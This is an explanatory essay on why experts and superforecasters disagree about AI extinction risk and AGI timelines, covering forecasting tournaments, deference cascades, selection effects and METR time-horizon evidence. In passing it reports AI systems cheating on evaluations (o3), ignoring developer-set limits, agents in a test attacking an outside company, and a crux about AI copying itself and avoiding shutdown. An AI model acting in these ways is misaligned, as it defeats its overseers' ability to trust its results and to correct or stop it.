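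Failed predictions of doom also have the problem that arose with lucky planets. Nobody would be alive to count a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would contain only failures whether such predictions were usually foolish or usually reasonable. Predictions of smaller disasters don't have this problem, because people survive to record them.

A forecaster who is unsure which class AI belongs to could take a weighted average of their risks. If he gives 90% weight to new technologies, with a risk of 0.1%, and 10% to new species, with a risk of 30%, his estimate is about 3.1%. Nearly all of that comes from new species, the class he thinks fits less well. A very low estimate therefore requires great confidence that the high-risk classes don't apply.

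### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters explained to one another their forecasts of threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's forecasts much in four months, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

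Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, so in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people for a more intensive exchange about AI alone. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, 2025) describes this exchange, and their 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes it more fully.

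Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The other eleven were worried specialists, mostly suggested by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum, and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

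Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition is much stricter than Carlsmith's, because a future in which AI rules over a large human population wouldn't count.

The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics seem to have contributed little to the small fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

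### The same arrival date, a different aftermath

Both groups defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They almost agreed on the chance that it would arrive by 2100, with a median of 88% among the worried participants and 90% among the sceptics. The arithmetic link therefore explains almost none of the difference between their final median risk estimates of 20% and 0.12%. Dividing those estimates by the chance of arrival gives a conditional risk of roughly 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics.

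But the groups may still have expected powerful AI at quite different times within the century. The worried group gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. They differed even more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

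The sceptics expected such a long gap after powerful AI because some important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind software, and AI might run out of useful training data. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median worried participant.

The disagreement shrank when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population or a large fall in well-being:

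| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

These are medians for separate questions, so the columns don't add up exactly. The worried group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate of any of these bad outcomes by then was less than five times theirs. Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates were close. So much of the gap comes from how catastrophe is defined, and much of the rest from the end date.

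### Looking for a crux

Participants also searched for cruxes that could be settled by 2030. The organisers chose 33 of about 250 ideas for quick forecasts and a few for longer ones. Each participant estimated the probability of an event and how their catastrophe estimate would change if it happened.

The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. A typical pair, whom the report calls Yael and Blake, shows how little even this would help:

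| | Yael (worried) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

Their combined forecasts put the chance of the finding at about 22%, so the expected gap is a little under 22 points, about 5% smaller than before. If METR did find these abilities, both would worry more, but their estimates would end up further apart. The expected gap shrinks mostly because Yael would worry less if METR found nothing alarming.

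Many ordinary signs of progress mattered less. The median person in either group would not change their estimate if AI sped up American economic growth before 2030, or wrote review articles and popular apps by itself. But one worried participant said the METR finding would add ten percentage points to a 35% estimate because it would mean shorter timelines. Another said it would also make an adequate policy response more likely, and couldn't say which effect would be larger.

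Even within each group, people disagreed about how explosive economic growth would affect the chance of catastrophe. Across both groups, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Such growth might show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, or that people could control very powerful AI. Most participants seem to have answered as Nadia did when she learned only the date, by considering everything the event would reveal about the world. Their answers therefore don't measure the direct effect of fast progress.

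The opinions of trusted peers were highly informative. If superforecasters became more worried about AI by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly expected their peers to have learned something, rather than planning to copy them.

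### Slow change and long arguments

Some of the disagreements had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought rapid extinction very unlikely. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which draws on an interview with Karger, adds that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient. Belief in slow change supports both a long timeline and a low conditional risk.

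The worried group started from what happened to other animals when people arrived. Large mammals died out on most continents, so humanity's prospects look grim once AI is far more capable. Blake replied that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. A forecaster who chooses species as the reference class still has to decide which species humanity would resemble.

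The groups also disagreed about arguments with many steps. Several sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for AI to cause extinction. If there are five such steps, and each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 8%. Several worried participants thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five of those, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving, so the risk is 67%.

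The individual numbers in both calculations might look reasonable, but the totals contradict each other. The first calculation covers only one route to extinction, and the second covers only one route to survival. A forecaster who multiplies a list of probabilities needs to check whether the outcome could also happen in a way that isn't on the list.

Distrust of long arguments affects estimates of conditional risk more clearly than it affects timelines. The sceptics accepted that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, but they wanted demonstrations before accepting that it would then develop dangerous goals and defeat everyone. This standard is sensible for most claims, but it works badly for a danger that might not be demonstrated until it was too late.

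### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025; revised September 2026) looked for similar differences among a larger group, using statements about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Two language models independently broke each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and a third combined their results. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal belief or a value judgement.

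The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. In 7,526 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. For each of these pairs, the researchers used models to look for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. Causal beliefs made up 40% of the roots but 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the roots but 11% of the premises. Facts and value judgements were less common among the roots than among the premises.

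Truong, Puranam and Koçak conclude that the debate is mainly about whether AI is designed or emergent. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists see a process whose abilities and failures its makers can't fully foresee. This difference could also affect timeline estimates, since AGI could come early if nobody has to understand intelligence first. However, the study didn't test that link, and the researchers grouped the arguments into larger questions by hand.

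The optimists' most common causal argument, made by ten guests, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another was that AI lacks harmful drives because people design it. News of faster progress would weaken the first argument, but someone who relied on the second could accept an early date for superintelligence and remain optimistic.

In one pair, Yann LeCun expected people to keep developing countermeasures as AI improved, as they have for other technologies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who considers superintelligence uncontrollable, replied that there is no second chance with an existential risk. They disagreed about whether experience with past technologies applies to a danger nobody could recover from, but most of their other disagreements depended on whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

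### Cause or justification

The arguments people give may not be what convinced them. They might choose a reference class that contains no extinctions because they already find extinction absurd, or build a model that predicts disaster because they are already frightened. The podcast study can't detect such motives because it analyses only the reasons people gave.

The 2023 collaboration can't settle the question either, because its organisers chose people for their catastrophe estimates and then noticed how they reasoned. Neither group kept to one method, either. The worried group's comparison with extinct mammals is an argument from past cases, and the sceptics' list of steps to extinction is a simple model of how extinction would happen.

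Other evidence suggests that the method of reasoning has some influence on estimates. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts for every extinction risk, including nuclear war and biological threats. The gap was much larger for AI, which general caution wouldn't explain. Past cases influenced at least one worried participant in the 2023 study, who lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

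Personality could influence both method and opinion. The sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, which suggests they may have been more conscientious. The Forecasting Research Institute would like to know whether people who distrust long theoretical arguments about AI also distrust them in other debates. Better still, researchers could randomly assign people with no settled opinion about AI to start either by listing past cases or by building a model, then compare the two groups' timelines and estimates of conditional risk.

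### Forecasts that came due

In 2022, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports that a 2025 follow-up found both groups had greatly underestimated near-term AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the benchmark results that occurred.

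Newer forecasts may also prove too slow. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

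These errors are a good reason to shorten timelines, even for forecasters who reason from past cases. If most earlier AI forecasts were too slow, they should expect the next one to be too slow as well. But the errors are much weaker evidence about conditional risk. Assuming that the world changes slowly led to poor forecasts of AI progress in mathematics, but the same assumption may still lead to accurate estimates of how hard it is to kill everyone.

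The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) suggests that superforecasters have substantially changed their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Here AGI means an AI system on sale that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most of the survey's panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

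Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by the median date gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 for superforecasters and by 2050 for experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, compared with 45.5% for experts. The comparison is rough because the definitions and the people differ, but the superforecasters' timelines seem to have shortened a lot, while the experts' have hardly changed.

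The 2026 survey doesn't include a catastrophe estimate, so it can't show whether superforecasters' estimates of that risk rose too. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Someone can expect a good outcome and still see a serious chance of disaster, so this is weak evidence about superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk.

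Forecasters have raised their estimates of a more specific danger, a human-caused epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters on how AI might help people cause one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they thought recent AI capabilities could make such an epidemic two to five times as likely. This fits the sceptics' preference for evidence about particular abilities over general arguments about superintelligence.

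If superforecasters still put AI extinction well below 1% even though they expect AGI much sooner, their low estimates must depend mainly on something other than the date, such as distrust of long arguments. If their estimates have risen several times over, they could be worried that there is less time to prepare, or they could have lost confidence that change will be slow. The forecast's 2100 end date would explain very little of the rise, because sceptics already thought powerful AI would probably arrive by then. Asking the same forecasters about an AGI that arrived in 2070 would help separate the two explanations. Their estimate for that case would also have risen if they had lost confidence in slow change, but not if they were only worried about having less time to prepare.

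## Shared communities and the spread of opinion

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, participants expected to change their catastrophe estimates a lot if people they trusted changed theirs. If enough people form opinions this way, a community can end up with short timelines and high catastrophe estimates even though neither belief supports the other.

A shared community can link short AI timelines and high catastrophe estimates in four ways. People can defer to someone they trust by adopting that person's opinion. In an information cascade, people set aside their own evidence and adopt an opinion one after another because others hold it. Selection can create the link without anyone changing their mind, because people who already hold both views may join or stay in a field. A shared mood, such as gloom, can affect a group's answers to many questions.

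### Borrowed numbers

Nobody has time to study every important question, so everyone has to defer to others on most of them, as *Tools for deferring gracefully* points out. But a borrowed forecast looks the same as one someone worked out independently. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* therefore asks people to explain where their dates come from, and suggests that p(doom) figures probably need the same treatment. In one of its sample explanations, a person spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into Cotra's biological anchors model and got a median of 2030. Without that explanation, readers could mistake the estimate for the result of years of study.

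In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered the essay's survey about whom they trusted on timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Some people may have named themselves because they were embarrassed to admit that they had no view of their own. One respondent thought they had probably named themselves, although Cotra's and Kokotajlo's timelines had strongly influenced them.

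Cotra later wrote that she now deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and engineers like him, because they had more practical experience with the latest systems. Greenblatt, commenting on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, says he can't fully separate his own judgement from other people's, because he formed his views by talking to so many of them. To avoid starting a cascade of deference, he usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring, though he thinks this makes little difference.

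Timelines and catastrophe estimates become linked when people defer to the same person on both. Suppose half of a community copies Kokotajlo's 2022 views and the other half copies Christiano's, which had longer timelines and a lower catastrophe estimate. In a survey of the community, short timelines would correlate perfectly with high catastrophe estimates, but the responses would contain only two independent opinions.

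Ben Garfinkel argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people even apart from his arguments. He cites the reaction to "Death with Dignity", an essay in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's death as almost certain. The essay had a large effect despite containing no significant new arguments, and Garfinkel can't imagine a similar essay by anyone else having nearly as much effect.

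A critic of Garfinkel replied that people should follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than almost anyone else's, while allowing for his overconfidence. Someone doing this might start at 10%, hear an estimate of 95% and move a third of the way towards it, to about 38%. That may be sensible for one person, but if ten friends do the same, a newcomer hears ten estimates of 38% that are all above 10% only because of one man's estimate.

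### A small cascade

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can ignore their own evidence. In a version of their model applied to AI, people take turns guessing whether AGI will arrive early or late. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each person has private evidence that points to the right answer two-thirds of the time. Everyone hears the guesses but not the evidence. Anyone who finds the two answers equally likely goes with their own evidence.

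1. Priya's evidence points to early, so she guesses early. The others can infer what her evidence was.
2. Tom's evidence also points to early, and he guesses early. If it had pointed to late, it would have cancelled out Priya's and he would have guessed late, so the others can infer his evidence too.
3. Lena's evidence points to late. Priya's and Tom's evidence makes early four times as likely as late, and hers halves those odds to two to one. She guesses early.
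4. The fourth person knows that Lena would have guessed early whatever her evidence was. Her guess adds nothing, so the fourth person faces the same choice she did and also guesses early.

After a hundred people have guessed "early", the group still has only Priya's and Tom's evidence, which makes "early" 80% likely. Someone who treated the hundred guesses as independent would be practically certain that "early" was correct.

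The first two people both have correct evidence with probability 4/9 and both have misleading evidence with probability 1/9. Otherwise their evidence conflicts, and the next two people start from the same position. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If 101 people each wrote down the answer their own evidence favored before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

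A cascade is also easy to break. If someone publishes a result that favours late by three to one, the odds on early fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so the next person whose evidence points to late will say so. The same result would barely shift a consensus of a hundred independent judgements.

AI forecasters usually give probabilities and reasons, which reveal more than a simple guess of "early" or "late". But their listeners can still count the same evidence more than once. Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena speak in turn, and each gives an honest probability of early arrival after hearing the earlier speakers. They would say 67%, 80% and 67%. Lena's 67% already takes everyone's evidence into account, so it is the right answer. A listener who treated the three numbers as independent evidence would multiply odds of 2, 4 and 2 to get 16 to one, or 94%.

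A formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions:

effective number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. If ρ were 0.3 (an invented figure), the average of 59 people's estimates would be only as accurate as the average of about three independent estimates, and asking a million people would barely improve it.

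### Shared moods

Carlsmith's estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. Such swings would mostly cancel out in a group average if people's moods varied independently, but a mood that spreads through a community pushes everyone's answers the same way.

Mood could also explain the reaction to "Death with Dignity". A reader who deferred to Yudkowsky would raise their estimate of AI catastrophe but have no reason to change their mind about pandemics, for example, while a reader whom the essay made gloomier might become more pessimistic about both. Heninger's general factor of doom is an explanation of the second kind, and there is still little evidence for it in AI.

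### Who joins and who answers

Suppose 400 people are divided evenly by whether they expect AGI soon and whether they worry about it, so that the two opinions are unrelated. Some then join the field of AI safety. The table shows how many would join if either opinion were enough to attract people, and how many if it usually took both:

| Opinion | Population | Either is enough | Usually takes both |
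|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon, worried | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| AGI soon, not worried | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| AGI late, worried | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| AGI late, not worried | 100 | 5 | 5 |

If either opinion is enough for someone to join a community, 50% of the members who expect AGI soon are worried about an AI catastrophe, compared with 89% of those who expect it late, a correlation of −0.39. If joining usually takes both opinions, the percentages are reversed and the correlation is +0.39. In both cases, nobody has changed their mind, and the two opinions are uncorrelated in the population.

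The same thing can happen when people decide whether to answer a survey or organisers decide whom to invite. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the write-up of the 2026 summit results, noted that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Those who worry about present-day AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and they are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

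Worry was probably close to a requirement for attending, while a short timeline only helped. If worry alone had decided who came, selection could have weakened a real correlation by leaving out unworried people, but it couldn't have created one. If a short timeline mattered more to people who were already worried, selection could have exaggerated the correlation. So the weak correlation at the summit could be too low or too high. Selection may also explain why the attendees' dates fell in a narrow range. By comparison, another commenter estimated that the middle half of AI Impacts' 2023 responses ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

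A critic of the summit survey thought the organisers had invited people from a cluster that represents perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. The organisers had also given attendees a reading list in which prominent members of the cluster urged more work on AI-enabled takeovers by people, such as a permanent dictatorship. In the survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that problem. An organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought the critic overstated it, because many attendees had probably answered before reading much. The organisers also soon began ranking the essays by attendees' votes, but readers tend to start at the top of a ranking, so early votes can also influence what others read and vote for. The reading list is a better reason to distrust the answers about resources than those about dates or catastrophe, because the critic didn't say it had promoted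 particular answers about those.

Surveys can also select people who have left an organisation. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports on questions sent directly to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and to people who had recently left OpenAI. A worried employee who resigns moves from the pool of current staff to the pool of former staff, so surveys of the two groups can differ even if nobody's opinion has changed.

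Self-selection could also bias surveys of machine-learning researchers. About 15% of those whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and roughly 40% of the respondents gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. If researchers with that opinion had been three times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up only 18% of everyone contacted. A difference that large seems unlikely, because the invitation said the survey was about progress in AI and didn't emphasise risk. Response rates differed by at most about 1.5-fold between groups such as academics and industry researchers. A difference of that size would put the share among everyone contacted at about 31%.

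### Incentives to dismiss the risk

People who doubt AI risk are also a selected group. Researchers who consider the danger serious may refuse to work on the most powerful systems, which leaves less worried researchers to build them. Those who stay have a financial reason to believe that their work is safe, and may also have a reason to expect success soon. Cotra has noted that some employees of AI companies predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025, as she would expect from their incentives and social surroundings. These influences would produce short timelines together with low catastrophe estimates, which would weaken the usual link between short timelines and high estimates.

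People also choose what to read. Field found that only 21% of the experts he surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for Carlsmith's point that power is useful for almost any goal. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they might have ignored them because the subject seemed silly. Either way, their lack of concern is weak evidence that the arguments are wrong.

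Funding could favour optimism even within AI safety. In the 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accuses the funder Open Philanthropy of rewarding long timelines and low estimates of risk. He says it held a contest for challenges to its views and gave all the prize money to entries that argued for longer timelines or lower risk. He also says that grant recipients learn to tell a funder what it wants to hear.

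Others in the discussion disagreed. One said that many of the funder's staff gave catastrophe more than a 10% chance and expected powerful AI within 30 years, and that most of its AI safety funding was aimed at such scenarios. Another pointed out that Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy projected billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. If the superforecasters had been trying to please the funder, they would have predicted faster progress. This is a good argument about the superforecasters, but it doesn't settle whether the contest was biased.

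Public statements can also be a misleading guide to expert opinion. One participant in the discussion recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that others would hear that AI was important and rush to build it, without accepting that it was dangerous.

### Good evidence or good company

People also come to agree when they share good evidence. This explains why doctors agree that smoking causes cancer, without any need for a theory of cascades. AI safety researchers read the same papers and test the same models, so they could agree for equally good reasons. Deferring to people who know more can also be sensible, and Cotra has a good reason for trusting Greenblatt.

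Garfinkel's critic went further and argued that the effective altruism movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over a decade was strong evidence that Yudkowsky was right. But deference would have produced the same shift, so it supports his views only to the extent that people changed their minds for their own reasons. A commenter on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* doubts that effective altruists' views on extinction are good evidence even when they have thought about it for a long time, because their motives for doing so make them a biased sample.

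People who began as sceptics are more informative, because selection for an existing belief can't explain their later concern. Garfinkel mentions Karnofsky, who was publicly rather dismissive of AI risk before he came to take it seriously. In a talk called *Will AI end everything?*, Katja Grace recalls that on her first day in America in 2008, her host urged her to drop what she was doing and work on AI risk. She wasn't convinced and said she would think about it. Deference might still explain both cases, since Karnofsky and Grace went on to spend years around others who were worried about AI.

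A better test would follow people over time. Researchers could ask everyone who applies to an AI safety fellowship for a timeline and a conditional risk, then ask the accepted and rejected applicants again a year later. With some further experiments, the possible causes should leave different traces:

| Main cause of agreement | Estimates on applying | Estimates after a year inside | Further sign |
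|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already high | Little changed | Applicants worry more than similar people who never applied |
| Deference | Ordinary | Higher | The same argument persuades more people under a famous name |
| Cascade | Ordinary | Higher | Groups settle on different answers depending on who speaks first |
| Mood | Ordinary | Higher | Estimates of unrelated dangers rise too |
| Good evidence | Ordinary | Higher | People who study the evidence alone reach similar conclusions |

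Researchers could also ask members to write down their reasons separately before any discussion. Agreement among ten people who cite ten different experiments is better evidence than agreement among ten who cite the same essay. Even then, some may have learned the reasons along with the conclusion, so the researchers would need to ask where each reason came from.

Comparing forecasts with later events provides another test, but mostly for timelines. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post said that Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned unusually high investment returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected. If so, their agreement about progress reflected knowledge. Nobody can check a catastrophe estimate this way. A newcomer who trusts a group because it was right about AI progress may also adopt its catastrophe estimate, although the group's success was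 evidence only for its judgement about progress.

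## Which evidence about AI progress bears on catastrophe

News about AI can bear on when AGI arrives, on how dangerous it would be whenever it arrives, or on a belief behind both opinions. A catastrophe estimate should respond differently in each case:

| What the evidence bears on | Example | How to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival only | Companies order more chips than expected | Shift the timeline, then add the direct effect and the effect of any end date |
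| A shared driver | AI software keeps improving faster on a fixed number of chips | Change credence in the driver first, then work out both opinions from it |
| Conditional risk only | A model ignores limits its developers set | Change conditional risk and leave the timeline alone |
| Several at once | AI speeds up research at a leading company | Split the evidence and count each part once |

A likelihood ratio shows how far to move. It compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

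likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that rewarding AI for results tends to produce systems that break rules to get them. She then learns that AI agents taking a test attacked an outside company. She would have given such an incident a 60% chance of happening by now if the claim were true and 20% if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her odds on the claim rise from 3 to 7 to 9 to 7, or about 56%. If she is sure that AGI is coming, and puts the risk of catastrophe given AGI at 40% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false, her catastrophe estimate rises from 15.5% to about 25%, while her timeline stays the same.

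If she had thought the attack equally likely either way, the ratio would be 1 and her estimate shouldn't change, however shocking the attack was.

### Spending on data centres

Companies have spent "hundreds of billions of dollars" on data centres and chips to train more powerful models, according to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025.

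This is almost entirely evidence about when AI will arrive, because money buys computation whether or not AI is easy to align. But only the unexpected part should shift a timeline, so someone who had already predicted growth of 70% learns very little from 77%. Even a large surprise should add little to the catastrophe estimate if nothing else changes, as when Nadia heard about the extra chips.

Spending can also be weak evidence about a driver. Executives see unreleased models before investors do, so a sudden increase in spending might mean that scaling is working better than outsiders realise, but it might equally mean that executives are afraid of falling behind.

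### The length of tasks that models complete

METR, the organisation that caught o3 cheating, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can finish. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve:

P(success on a task that takes a person time t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon describes task difficulty, and AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

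| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR (2026), whose January update put the doubling time of models' horizons at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

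In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". METR can find a model's limit only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. If a model with a true horizon of 20 hours is about as likely to score 30 hours as a model with a true horizon of 60 hours, the likelihood ratio is near 1, and a score of 30 hours barely helps us tell them apart.

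The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those human times could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even if the doubling time is steady, some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore within this easier range, unlike the later gains.

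These measurements have shortened some timelines. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she guessed that it would exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it. She also doubted that AI needs a horizon of years to complete years-long projects, because people split large projects into pieces that take a few weeks. If AI agents could do the same, AGI might need a shorter horizon than the chart seems to imply.

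Others think the chart deserves much less weight. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, unlike most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we learn "almost nothing" from the chart about whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten humanity, which amounts to a likelihood ratio near 1. That is too strong for timelines, because a model that can write software for hours is surely more likely in a world where AGI is near. The claim is fairer when applied to the chart's direct bearing on conditional risk, because a time horizon doesn't measure what a system will do with its abilities.

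### How the gains were made

A longer horizon can still be evidence for a shared driver. This depends on where the gains came from, which the chart doesn't show, as Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out. There are at least four possibilities:

- More computation went into training. This supports the scaling hypothesis, which shortens timelines but can push conditional risk either way.
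- Developers used more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The gains may not carry over to other work, so timelines should shorten less. But people who fear that rewards will override what a model learned from human writing have more reason to worry.
- Developers added tools, such as programs that run and check code. Marcus credits these with much of the recent advance, and takes it as support for combining neural networks with older methods.
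- AI did part of the research. This supports the feedback loop described earlier, which both shortens timelines and raises conditional risk.

METR's next update gave some support to the second possibility. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Weak judgement is a reason to expect AGI later, but it is less reassuring about conditional risk, since safety research may need judgement more than capability research does.

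The fourth possibility caused most of the alarm in November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that its models' scores on a broad index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused it. The acceleration therefore wasn't simply another effect of spending.

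Tom Davidson of Forethought split this evidence in two. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He divided the loop into three stages:

1. Better models supply more research labour. He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed.
2. More labour produces more effective research. He changed his mind only slightly here, because a doubling of speed rules out severe shortages of computing power for experiments but not shortages that begin later.
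3. More research produces better models. This looked a little stronger than before, although the more of the speed-up AI's labour explains, the less is left over as evidence for this stage.

Six days later Davidson published a revised version, which added that many people had noticed the evidence for early arrival but missed the evidence for an explosion. His method avoids counting the same acceleration three times.

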